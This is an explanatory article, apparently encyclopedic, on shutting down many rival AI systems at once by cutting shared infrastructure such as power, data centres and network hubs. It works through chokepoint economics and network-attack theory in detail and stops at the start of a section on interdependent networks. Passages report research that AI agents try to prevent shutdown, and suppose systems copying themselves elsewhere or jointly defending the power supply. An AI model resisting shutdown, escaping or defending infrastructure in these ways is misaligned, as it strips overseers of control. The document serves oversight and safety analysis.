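# Shared physical chokepoints as an off-switch for many independent AI systems

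## The claim that rival AI systems share an off-switch

A collective off-switch for artificial intelligence is an action on shared infrastructure that stops many AI systems at once, whatever their goals and whoever owns them. Nobody has built a single device that does this. The idea depends on the fact that an AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The largest models run on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that need constant electricity and cooling. The models reach the outside world through communication networks. Companies that compete in AI often use the same chips, buildings, grids and cables. If people can stop this equipment, they might not have to find, persuade or defeat the systems one by one.

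A shared off-switch matters most in a multipolar world, where there are several powerful AI systems or coalitions and none dominates. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that an AI kill switch would be like the one big switch that stops every machine in a factory, but that for AI it is still more an aspiration than a reality. Such a switch is hard even to picture when there are many systems with many owners.

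### Why many systems seem to have no switch

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which AI brings about human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, competing firms buy software that does the work of managers, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction and utilities. By the time people agree that these firms are pursuing harmful objectives, the firms' facilities are heavily defended and the population depends on them to survive. In a variant, governments find no way to close the firms without civil war. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, but the outcome is the same. Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives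 the process and that almost any firm can fill almost any role in it, so shutting down "this or that AI system or company" will not be enough.

When many AI systems run independently, there is no single machine to unplug or owner to command. Bargaining doesn't solve this, because a deal with one owner binds only that owner, and its customers may move to the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that stopping one instance of a system ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or people can interrupt them too.

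### Independent goals, common means

The remaining systems need not depend on one another if they all depend on something else that people can stop. Systems with independent goals can still rely on the same means to pursue them.

Suppose three rival AI systems, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have different owners and conflicting aims. Alder runs a software business, Birch trades commodities and Cedar designs drugs. Each would gain if the others failed, but all three rent their computing from the same two cloud companies. Those companies buy chips from the same makers, and their data centres draw on the same few power grids, spread across two countries. If Alder's owner turns it off, Birch and Cedar keep running, but if the data centres lose all their power, all three stop, without anyone needing to work out what the systems were aiming at.

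Some rival AI companies buy computing power from the same suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing power. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with these two direct rivals, and Microsoft has large agreements with both. The count takes contracts at face value, including upper limits that the buyers may never reach. Anthropic has also arranged to rent from Google and SpaceX, which both develop their own AI models, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. However, companies that share a supplier don't necessarily share a building. Amazon could house two customers in different data centres on different grids, so that a failure at one site would leave the other customer running.

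Engineers treat this pattern as a hazard called common cause failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines it as the failure of several items, otherwise considered independent, from a single cause. The IEC notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. For example, two backup generators in the same basement are little better than one if the basement floods. A collective off-switch would be a deliberate use of this hazard, but the hazard can also undermine the shutdown itself. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look separate may fail together because they rely on the same communications or infrastructure, and people coordinating a shutdown will probably be using some of the networks they mean to cut.

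Critch's essay gives this reply some support. It describes a group walking to a restaurant, where talking the whole group out of going can be easier than holding back one member. Critch uses this example to argue for changing the rules of competition, and does not propose cutting anyone's power. Still, the automated firms in the story need materials, a place to build and electricity, even though they no longer depend on human managers.

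### What counts as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place, supplier or facility that many systems depend on and cannot quickly replace. Closing one is one way to operate a collective off-switch. A selective shutdown stops one AI system or operator and leaves the others running, as when both cloud companies cancel Alder's account. The kill-switch bill that Hall describes concerns selective shutdown. It would require AI developers to keep a way to stop their own products.

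The same equipment can often shut down one AI system or many. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at many levels, from hardware to software, with narrow and broad interventions at each. A network operator can block one address or cut the links among many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Each level also has an owner with the technical means to carry out a shutdown order, and that owner may not be the company that built the AI. In the running example, the people who operate the breakers work for the cloud companies and utilities, not for Alder, Birch or Cedar.

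How quickly a chokepoint can stop a system depends on the type of dependency it controls. An operating dependency, such as electricity, is something the system needs at every moment to run. A replacement dependency, such as new chips, is something it needs only to repair, renew or expand. If the only factory able to make Birch's chips closes tomorrow, Birch keeps trading with the chips it already has. So even a supplier with no substitute can be useless for stopping a system quickly.

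People often call something a chokepoint when it is only large or central, such as a hub, which is a network node with far more links than most others. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit hubs in the world economy, either by watching what passes through them or by cutting adversaries off, which it calls the chokepoint effect. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together could do both. In internet communications, the United States had jurisdiction over the hub companies and could make them hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries out. A hub is not a chokepoint if traffic can go around it, and even a chokepoint is of little use as an off-switch unless someone has the power to close it.

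A market leader is not a chokepoint if its customers can quickly switch to substitutes. Farrell told the magazine Japan Spotlight in 2022 that a choke point is something "you simply cannot get anywhere else very easily". Australian coal fails this test because China could buy coal from other sellers at a higher price. The system for clearing dollar payments passes because a bank cannot operate globally without access to it. Farrell also gave the example of face masks, where a country that withheld them would have leverage only until others set up their own machines. The meaning of "quickly" in the definition therefore depends on the length of the shutdown. If Cedar needs a month to replace a supplier, that supplier is a chokepoint for a one-week shutdown, but losing it would only delay Cedar's recovery in a shutdown meant to last a year.

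Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores cloud computing at 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms, and the machines that print the most advanced chips at 10,000, since one company makes them all. The index measures how a market is divided among firms, but a shutdown has to reach physical sites. If seven cloud companies relied on one grid, a single power cut could affect them all. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly argues that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same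 foundry, cloud or energy-starved region. It also ties chokepoint power to existing stocks, the cost of switching, the time buyers need to approve a new supplier's product, and the time it takes to build new capacity, none of which market share measures.

Finally, a chokepoint differs from a stop command inside a model, which works only if the model responds to it as its designers intended. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) surveys research on designing AI agents that behave properly when people try to shut them down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites three theorems showing that agents that meet modest-looking conditions often try to prevent anyone from pressing their shutdown button, even when this leaves them worse off in other ways. A power cut works whatever the model's dispositions. So does Nitzberg's suggestion to Hall, a chip that stops unless an approved message arrives every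 minute, because it acts on the hardware under Alder, Birch and Cedar alike. An AI system's dispositions still matter, because it may be able to copy itself elsewhere before the power is cut.

### The five survival dependencies

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a list of what there is to cut. The subject is loss of control, a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's term for the infrastructure that AI systems need in order to survive and operate is "survival dependencies", and the framework, which also sorts incidents by severity and proposes automatic circuit breakers for some of them, names at least five:

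- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the facilities that make things
- power generation and distribution

The order runs roughly from the least collateral damage to the most. Data centres and power are clearly operating dependencies. Robots and production are mainly replacement dependencies for a system like Alder, which can write software for a long time without new servers or robots to install them. Networks fall in between. A model can keep computing in a building with no outside connection, but Birch cannot trade without one, and the parts of a system spread over several sites cannot communicate with each other.

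According to Gruetzemacher, all five are necessary for an advanced AI system to function at global scale, but some are enough on their own for it to survive in one locality or region. Cutting any one of them might therefore end a system's worldwide operation but leave it running somewhere. Gruetzemacher accepts this for the first stage of a response, containment, which has to take away the system's freedom to operate but need not destroy it. A later stage has to remove the threat before anyone restores service. "Stopping" a system here likewise means only that it ceases to act at scale for as long as the cut lasts.

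### The argument in seven premises

With these terms in place, the case for a collective off-switch runs as follows.

1. The rival systems depend on some of the same infrastructure.
2. A small number of places or suppliers provide that infrastructure.
3. People can reach those places and stop them fast enough, before the systems move or do the harm that people fear.
4. Little that is dangerous runs anywhere else.
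5. The cost of the shutdown is bearable, given the danger.
6. Somebody has trigger authority, the legal and practical power to order the shutdown and see it through.
7. The AI systems do not jointly prevent it.

Therefore people can stop all the systems at once, even where they could not switch off, or bargain with, any one of them.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because it needs a small number of local acts to add up to a global one. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do". Reach and authority are separate premises because either can be missing without the other. For example, an engineer who could open a breaker in a minute may still have to wait for a judge's approval. *Pulling the Plug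 on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) treats the system's location, on-site backup power and legal uncertainties as distinct obstacles to a power shutdown in the United States.

Some of the premises can fail partially, because shared dependence, concentration, the amount that runs elsewhere and the harm from using the switch are all matters of degree. If Cedar's owner moves a third of its work to a private site with its own generators, the switch still stops Alder, Birch and most of Cedar. If the three systems spread from six sites to sixty, people have to close ten times as many buildings in the same number of hours. If using the switch would do more harm, it would still work, but the danger would have to be greater to justify using it.

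These premises are matters of degree, but each fails completely past some point. If the three systems share nothing, no single switch can stop them all. If the shutdown would do more harm than the systems, nobody has a reason to order it. Where the fourth premise fails depends on how danger grows with computing power. If Cedar is dangerous only when it runs on ten thousand chips, a copy on twenty is a nuisance that people can track down later. But if one small copy can do the harm, the shutdown fails even if it stops 99 per cent of Cedar.

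Speed, authority and the absence of joint resistance are closer to all or nothing. A power cut that comes after Birch has done its damage prevents none of it. Even if the other six premises are true, every machine keeps running if nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, if the operators ignore the order, or if all three systems jointly defend the power supply and succeed. Partial success is also less reliable for these premises. Authority over half of the data centres may achieve very little if the systems can shift their work to the other half.

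Readers also can't estimate the strength of the argument by giving each of the seven premises a probability and multiplying them, because the premises are not independent. When more customers share a data centre or a grid, people have fewer sites to shut down, but each shutdown also stops more hospitals, banks and water companies along with Alder, Birch and Cedar.

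## Why networks with hubs survive accidents but break under targeted attack

The argument's second premise is that a few places or suppliers provide the infrastructure that rival AI systems share. Its best-known theoretical support is a result about networks that physicists published around 2000. A network with a few very well-connected hubs can lose most of its nodes by accident and stay connected, but it breaks into disconnected pieces if someone removes a few per cent of its nodes, starting with the hubs. If AI infrastructure has this shape, closing a small share of the sites could cut nearly all the others off from one another.

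### Nodes, links and degrees

A network is a set of nodes with links joining some pairs of them, such as data centres joined by cables or substations joined by power lines. A node's degree is its number of links, so a data centre with cables to three others has degree 3. Two nodes can reach each other if a chain of links connects them. A cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach each other, and in a working network the largest cluster contains nearly all the nodes. When a node fails, its links fail too, and other nodes may lose their only route to the rest. As more nodes fail, the largest cluster shrinks until it holds a negligible share of the network. The critical fraction, or threshold, is the share of nodes that must fail before this happens.

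Physicists call a network homogeneous when all its nodes have similar degrees. The standard example is the random graph of the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Most nodes therefore have a degree close to the average, and a node with ten times the average degree practically never occurs.

In a scale-free network, by contrast, the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, k^(−α). If the exponent α is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and nodes with 2,000 links are rarer than nodes with 1,000 by the same factor. This decline is slow enough that a big network has some enormous hubs, alongside many nodes with only one or two links.

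### Accidents and attacks on the same network

In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two kinds of network by computer simulation in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. Each model network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, for an average degree of 4. They grew the scale-free network one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Then they removed nodes either at random, to imitate accidents, or from the highest degree down, to imitate an attacker who knows the network. As they removed nodes, they measured the size of the largest cluster and the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

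Removing a random 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes left its average path length unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In the homogeneous network, paths lengthened by about the same amount in both cases. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a random failure nearly always hits a node that few paths run through. The hubs provide most of the connections between the other nodes. In an illustration with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to over 60 per cent of the scale-free network, but only 27 per cent of the homogeneous one.

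Albert and colleagues also tried this on a map of the Internet at the time, with 6,209 domains and 12,200 links. A domain is a whole network under one operator, such as an Internet provider, and may contain hundreds of routers. Removing 2.5 per cent of the domains at random left path lengths unchanged, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the average path length. Removing about 3 per cent in this way, or some 186 domains, broke the map into fragments. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, reports that the map could absorb the random loss of 60 per cent of its domains. Engineers have since disputed whether the physical Internet has hubs of this kind, and a map of domains leaves out the equipment inside them.

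The preprint of the 2000 paper also gives critical fractions for the two model networks, but these are doubtful. It gives a threshold of 28 per cent for the homogeneous network, whether nodes are removed at random or starting with the most connected. The standard formula, which the later review also derives, gives 75 per cent for random removal at an average degree of 4. *Nature* printed an erratum to the article in 2001, and the model thresholds are best left out of the argument. The review repeats the 3 per cent figure for the Internet map.

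### When a large cluster exists

The formula comes from Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000). They acknowledge that the mathematicians Molloy and Reed had already found its main ingredient in a different way. The formula is based on following links from node to node. Suppose you start at a node in the large cluster and follow one of its links to a neighbour. If the neighbour has no other link, you can go no further. For the cluster to extend across the network, the nodes you reach this way must have, on average, at least two links, one to arrive by and one to leave by.

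The average degree of a neighbour is higher than the average degree of a node, because a node with k links is k times as likely to be at the end of a given link as a node with one. Weighting each node by its degree gives the neighbour's average degree, which physicists write as κ (kappa):

κ = mean(k²) / mean(k)

Suppose one node has links to nine others, which have no links among themselves. The ten nodes have 18 link ends between them, so the mean degree is 1.8. The mean of the squared degrees is (81 + 9)/10 = 9, and dividing this by the mean degree gives κ = 9/1.8 = 5. This is the average number of links held by a node at the end of a random link, and it is higher than the mean degree because half of all the link ends belong to the hub.

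A large cluster exists as long as κ is above 2. The derivation assumes that, apart from their degrees, nodes link at random. It also ignores loops, which are rare in a big random network near its breaking point.

Now let a fraction p of the nodes fail at random. A neighbour reached along a surviving link still has that link. It had κ₀ − 1 others on average, where κ₀ is the value before the failures, and each of those survives with probability 1 − p, since the node at the far end must survive too. The new value of κ is therefore 1 + (κ₀ − 1)(1 − p). The network breaks when this falls to 2, which happens at the critical fraction

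p = 1 − 1/(κ₀ − 1)

In a random graph, κ₀ is the mean degree plus one, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(mean degree). With a mean degree of 4, this gives 1 − 1/4, the 75 per cent mentioned above.

Scale-free networks behave differently because squaring the degrees gives the hubs great weight. Larger networks have larger hubs, and if the exponent is 3 or less, the mean of k² keeps growing as the network does. So κ₀ grows without bound, 1/(κ₀ − 1) shrinks towards zero and the threshold tends to 1. In the limit, random failures break the network only if they remove every node.

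Cohen and colleagues considered an exponent of 2.5, their estimate for the Internet, and a minimum degree of 1. The largest hub in a network of N nodes then has about N^(2/3) links, and κ₀ is the square root of that number. In a network of a million nodes, the largest hub has about 10,000 links, κ₀ is about 100, and the threshold is 1 − 1/99, or roughly 99 per cent.

The 99 per cent figure overstates what survives in practice, because the large cluster shrinks as its nodes fail and holds few of them near the end. Real hubs can also take only a limited number of links. Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility* (2000), solved the problem exactly for networks in which nodes with far more than 100 links are very rare, and found a threshold of 83 per cent at exponent 2.5, which is still high.

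Unplanned failures of individual sites, even many of them, are unlikely to disconnect a network with hubs. This is discouraging for a collective off-switch, because whoever wants to break the network has to choose the targets.

### Removing the hubs

*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) extends the formula to an attacker who removes the best-connected nodes first. Removing these hubs lowers κ and strips the surviving nodes of every link that led to a hub. Losing those links has the same effect as cutting a certain share of the survivors' links at random, so the earlier condition still applies, with new values for κ and the share of lost links.

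The case of exponent 2.5 and minimum degree 1 can be worked by hand if degrees may take any value from 1 upwards, as a smooth curve. Say the attacker removes every node with more than K links. Three quantities follow from the curve:

- The removed nodes are a share K^(−1.5) of all nodes.
- They hold a share 1/√K of all link ends, so each link of a surviving node has that chance of leading to a removed node.
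- Among the surviving nodes, κ is √K before they lose any links.

A neighbour therefore has √K − 1 onward links on average, of which a share 1 − 1/√K survives. The network breaks when exactly one is left:

(√K − 1)(1 − 1/√K) = 1

Multiplying out gives √K + 1/√K = 3, so √K = (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, and K is about 6.85. The critical fraction is K^(−1.5), or about 0.056. Random failures would have to remove nearly every node to break up a large network with these degrees, but an attacker who targets the hubs needs to remove only about 5.6 per cent.

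The result depends little on the exponent and far more on the minimum degree. With a minimum degree of 1, the same equation never gives a critical fraction above about 6 per cent, whatever the exponent. If every node has at least two links, the equation at exponent 2.5 becomes 2x + 1/x = 4, where x² is the ratio of the largest surviving degree to the smallest, and the critical fraction rises to about 20 per cent. This matters for infrastructure because operators of important sites often pay for a second connection. If Birch's owner and everyone else did so, an attacker might have to close more than three times as many sites.

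An attack can slow a network before breaking it apart. Cohen and colleagues calculated that close to the critical fraction, the average path through the largest cluster grows as the square root of the number of nodes in it, whereas in a well-connected network it grows only as the logarithm. If a cluster near its breaking point were a hundred times larger, its paths would be ten times longer, so messages would pass through many more intermediate nodes. Long delays might be nearly as bad as disconnection for Birch, which trades commodities, but Cedar could keep designing drugs over a slow connection.

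### The objection about dead ends

A node has a whole number of links, but the smooth curve treats the number as continuous, which is inaccurate at low degrees, where most nodes are. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, repeated the calculation with whole-number degrees and found that the smooth version "seriously overestimates the resilience" of scale-free networks to deliberate damage. In their exact calculation, the network breaks when the sum of k(k − 1)P(k) over the surviving degrees falls to the original mean degree, where P(k) is the share of nodes with k links. For exponent 2.5, this means that the sum of k^(−0.5) − k^(−1.5), from k = 1 up to the largest surviving degree, has to fall to about 2.612. The sum is 2.74 when all nodes with up to nine links remain and 2.44 when only those with up to eight remain, so the network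 breaks while the attacker is removing the nodes with nine links, when about 1.8 per cent of all nodes have gone.

Dorogovtsev and Mendes trace the gap to dead ends, which are nodes with only one link. Dead ends can't connect other nodes to each other, so a network with more of them breaks sooner. With whole-number degrees, about 75 per cent of the nodes are dead ends at exponent 2.5. In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009) used a rounded version of the smooth curve, in which the share is about 65 per cent. They tested both versions in simulations of 100,000 nodes, along with homogeneous networks that had the same average degrees. They counted a network as broken once its largest cluster held less than 5 per cent of the nodes.

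| Network | Random failures: theory | Random failures: simulation | Attack on hubs: theory | Attack on hubs: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, smooth curve (mean degree 2.6) | 100% | 74% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Homogeneous, mean degree 2.6 | 62% | 59% | 18% | 19% |
| Scale-free, whole-number degrees (mean degree 1.9) | 100% | 67% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Homogeneous, mean degree 1.9 | 47% | 45% | 8% | 9% |

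The objection is correct, but it strengthens the conclusion because it means hub networks are easier to break on purpose. The simulations also weaken the original result's famous contrast between hub networks and homogeneous ones. A homogeneous network breaks after losing 19 per cent of its nodes if the best-connected go first, compared with 59 per cent if nodes fail at random. Random failures also break a finite scale-free network well before every node has gone.

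Magnien and colleagues add that counting only the nodes removed makes the attack look more efficient than it is. The 5.6 per cent of nodes in the worked example hold 38 per cent of all link ends, and removing them eliminates 62 per cent of the links. In the comparable homogeneous network, the simulated attack removed a similar share of the links, 60 per cent, before the network broke. So if sites with more connections are harder to close, attacking the hubs is less efficient than their small number suggests. Which links are removed still matters. In simulations of the smooth version, cutting links at random broke the network only when 90 per cent had gone.

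### A small share can be a large number

For a given exponent, the thresholds are fixed shares of the network, so the number of sites people would have to close to operate an off-switch grows in proportion to the network. For the 2000 map of Internet domains, 3 per cent meant about 186 operators. In a network of a million nodes with exponent 2.5, even the lower threshold of 1.8 per cent means 18,000 closures. The second premise requires sites few enough for people to reach in time, and a scale-free structure alone doesn't establish that there are.

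Callaway and colleagues noticed that researchers were calling the same networks both robust and fragile, and showed that both descriptions fit the same data. At exponent 2.7, the network seems fragile because removing about 1 per cent of its nodes destroys the large cluster. But that 1 per cent includes every node with more than ten links. An attacker who removes only the nodes with hundreds of links leaves the network connected, which is why it also seems robust. In the worked example above, the attacker also has to remove every node with seven or more links. Many of these would be ordinary local sites that nobody would think to list as chokepoints.

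Listing the hubs requires a map of the network, which the people ordering a shutdown may not have. Gallos, Cohen and colleagues, in *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* (2005), studied attackers with only partial knowledge. In one version, a node's chance of removal is proportional to its number of links. At a degree exponent of 2.5, this lowers the share of nodes that must be removed to break the network from nearly all, under random removal, to about 25 per cent. With full knowledge of the hubs, the share falls to about 7 per cent in their networks. Magnien and colleagues tested a cruder rule, removing nodes at random but sparing those with only one link, and the scale-free networks broke at 20 to 29 per cent.

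An attacker with partial knowledge can therefore still do much of the damage. The same reasoning applies to partial obedience. Suppose a government orders all network operators to disconnect, and 70 per cent of them comply. If compliance is unrelated to size, the order works like a random failure. The smooth version broke at 74 per cent in simulations, so the remaining operators would still form a sizeable connected cluster. If the 70 per cent include all the hubs, the network breaks up long before all the complying operators have disconnected. If the hubs refuse, the order may do less damage than random failures would. The theory gives a reason to secure the cooperation of the best-connected operators first, and to worry about any hub outside the government's reach.

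### Connected is not the same as working

The critical fraction describes whether paths exist between nodes, not whether the nodes still work. This matters for an off-switch because a node can keep running after it loses its connections, or stop running while its connections are intact.

A network can stop working while it is still connected. Albert and Barabási point out that in their models, removing a node affects others only by taking away links. In a real network, traffic from a lost hub moves to other routers, which may not have the capacity for it, so one failure can cause a cascade. An attack might therefore bring a service down well before it removes the critical fraction of nodes. The models also treat each network by itself, although power grids and communication networks depend on each other.

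A bigger problem for the off-switch is that nodes can keep working after the network has fallen apart. In the worked example, 94 per cent of the nodes remain when the large cluster disappears. If these nodes are data centres and the links are cables, each still has electricity and can keep computing alone, and sites in the same fragment can still work together. If the links are power lines, a fragment with no generator loses power immediately, but one with its own power station may keep its machines running if supply and demand can be balanced.

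## How far the hub result applies to real infrastructure

The formula for an attack on hubs assumes that nodes link to each other at random, apart from their degrees. Engineers choose links deliberately. When a company lays a cable between two cities, the route depends on its budget, its customers and the limits of its equipment. The resulting network may therefore have the degree distribution of a scale-free network without having the same weak points.

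### Same degrees, different weak points

A network with one hub of six links, six nodes with two links each and six dead ends with one link each can be wired in different ways. In a version called Star, the hub links to all six two-link nodes, and each of those leads to one dead end. In a version called Tail, the hub links directly to five dead ends, and its sixth link leads to a chain of all six two-link nodes, which finishes at the last dead end.

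Removing the most connected node breaks Star into six pairs. In Tail, it isolates five dead-end nodes and leaves the other seven connected. The most damaging node to remove in Tail is the first one in the chain. It has only two links, but removing it splits the network into two groups of six, so ranking nodes by degree would put the wrong target first.

*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) proposed a measure that separates such cases. It multiplies the degrees at the two ends of each link and adds up the products, which gives 84 for Star and 64 for Tail. Dividing by the highest total that the same degrees allow gives a score of 1 for Star and 0.76 for Tail. Random construction almost always produces networks with high scores, so a theory of random networks is of little use for low-scoring ones.

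Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) argue in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that engineering tends to produce low scores. They studied routers, the machines that pass data from one cable to another, in Abilene, an American academic network that published exactly what hardware it used. Its core was a sparse mesh of routers in 11 cities, joined by fast long-distance links. A router can process only so much traffic, so one with many links has to run them slowly. Long cables are expensive, so operators merge the traffic of many customers onto a few of them. Both constraints push routers with many links to the edge of the network, where they collect slow connections from users. Losing one of these routers cuts off those users and hardly anyone else. Doyle and colleagues report the same pattern in regional academic networks and commercial providers.

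Doyle and colleagues then compared two small model networks with identical degrees. One copied Abilene's design and scored 0.34 on the measure above, and the other had its hubs in the middle and scored 1. The Abilene-like model could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, because the central hubs of the other model became bottlenecks. They then deleted about 20 per cent of the routers, the most damaging first, and rerouted the traffic after each loss. The Abilene-like model proved robust, but the hub model was fragile and, even intact, carried less traffic than the Abilene-like model did after heavy damage.

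The mesh also has limits. In *ELASTICITY* (2008), Sydney, Scoglio and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of the nodes from these and other networks and averaged the share of traffic that survived as they did so. When they removed the best-connected nodes first, the Abilene-like model scored 0.44 and the hub model 0.22, although the Abilene-like model deteriorated badly once half its nodes had gone. When they removed nodes at random, it scored 0.23, the lowest of all the networks tested, against 0.41 for the hub model. A map of Abilene itself scored about 0.37 in both tests, so the real design was steadier than the model based on it. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list for network operators complained in 2005 that Doyle and colleagues had relied on models and one small network. The contributor wrote that nobody had yet refuted the tests on measured router maps, in which networks degraded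 badly when hubs failed, but allowed that those maps might be faulty.

None of this overturns Albert and colleagues' result for the Internet, because they mapped domains, and the capacity of a single router doesn't limit how many other operators a whole domain can connect to. Very large hubs do exist at the domain level. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) used a map of 26,475 domains from CAIDA, an Internet measurement group, and estimated a power-law exponent of about 2.1 for the 213 domains with more than 42 links. But how the domains are wired together also matters, since *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compared three domain-level maps with artificial variants and found that the degree distribution alone didn't determine how well a network withstood attack.

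Shutting off AI systems at the router level means reaching individual machines, and the machines with the most links are mostly the wrong ones to close. At the domain level, it means getting a company to turn off everything it runs, possibly in many countries.

### The dispute over how common scale-free networks are

The hub result would also matter less if few real networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets from biology, society, technology, transport and information. They fitted a power law to the highest degrees in each, checked whether the fit was plausible and compared it with other curves. Only 4 per cent met their strictest standard, and 49 per cent showed no evidence of scale-free structure, direct or indirect. A log-normal curve, which can also produce very large hubs, fitted at least as well as a power law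 in 88 per cent of cases.

Only 8 per cent of technological networks showed no evidence of scale-free structure, compared with 49 per cent of all networks. Of the technological networks, 28 per cent met the second-strictest standard, which requires a plausible power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. About half of the CAIDA domain maps met that standard. By contrast, 46 of the 49 road networks showed no evidence. The overall figure of 49 per cent partly reflects the choice of data, because fungal growth networks made up 28 per cent of the collection and none of them showed any evidence.

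In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues objected that an earlier version of the study tested for unrealistically pure power laws. Even the standard model, in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones, does not produce a pure power law. Their own test allowed the degree distribution to take any shape at low degrees, provided that it approached a power law at high ones. They applied three estimators to 115 networks, and 49 per cent of the undirected ones qualified as scale-free. But they accepted any exponent below 5, whereas extreme tolerance of random failures requires an exponent of 3 or less. Some of the networks they counted as scale-free would therefore lack this tolerance.

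*Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) goes further and argues that no formal test can settle the matter, because almost nothing is known about how quickly the estimators approach the true exponent. Wang found that two fitting rules disagreed about whether the exponent was above or below 3 for 10.6 per cent of 3,440 degree lists from Broido and Clauset's collection. For one network of physics co-authors, the estimate changed from about 4 to about 7 depending on how many nodes the search could include.

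Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things, one about real, finite networks and the other about the ideal forms those networks would approach if they grew forever. Holme adds that most researchers had come to care more about whether a network has very large hubs than whether a power law fits it exactly.

That attitude is sensible for a planned shutdown. The exponent matters most for accidents. In simulations by Magnien and colleagues, an attack on the best-connected nodes had to remove about five times as many nodes from a homogeneous network as from a scale-free one. That difference could make a shutdown impractical, but choosing targets helps in both kinds of network.

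Counting hubs is also a poor way to track a shutdown in progress. In *Scale-freeness under node removal*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed nodes from scale-free networks of 100,000 nodes, with a probability that rose with each node's degree (its number of links). After 20 per cent of the nodes had gone, the degree distribution still looked closer to a scale-free one than to a random one, but the networks failed a stricter test that compares samples of different sizes. Networks that had lost the same share at random generally passed. Jeong and colleagues caution that degree statistics do not directly capture connectivity. People running a shutdown would therefore have to check which sites can still reach each other.

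### Cutting connections and cutting supplies

A collective off-switch has to stop the nodes themselves, and they may keep working even if closing a few sites breaks the network into pieces. Whether they stop depends on the kind of network. For example, three data centres, one running Alder, one Birch and one Cedar, might share an Internet exchange and an electricity substation. In a network diagram, the exchange and the substation look the same, since each is a hub with three links. If the exchange closes, Birch can no longer trade and Alder can't deliver its software, but all three data centres keep computing and Cedar goes on designing drugs. If the substation closes, all three stop once their batteries and generator fuel run out.

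The lines to the exchange form a communication network, in which a node that loses its links is cut off. The lines to the substation form a dependency network, in which a node that loses its supplier stops working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the physics, calls these connectivity links and dependency links. The off-switch claim requires dependency links. The same cable can be either kind, depending on the system. If Alder's model were split across two buildings and could not run in either one alone, the cable between them would be a dependency link.

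The number of sites people must close to break up a communication network grows with the network's size, but in a dependency network it depends on the number of suppliers. If the substation fed 300 data centres instead of three, people would still have to close only one site.

Backup suppliers remove this advantage. If a second substation could carry the full load and had lines to all three data centres, closing only one substation would not shut down any of them. A generator at Cedar's data centre supplies only that site. If every data centre had its own generator and a lasting supply of fuel, there would be as many generators to close as data centres. The target is therefore the smallest set of suppliers whose loss would leave every site without one, and a list of the largest suppliers does not identify that set.

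Communication networks are also difficult targets because turning equipment off is the kind of damage the Internet handles best. Doyle and colleagues point out that the Internet's rules for moving data route traffic around any component that disappears, whether by accident or attack. They say its real weakness is components that stay on and misbehave, such as hijacked machines that use the same rules to spread harm.

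### When two networks need each other

Power grids use communication networks to control their equipment, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models what happens when two networks depend on each other.

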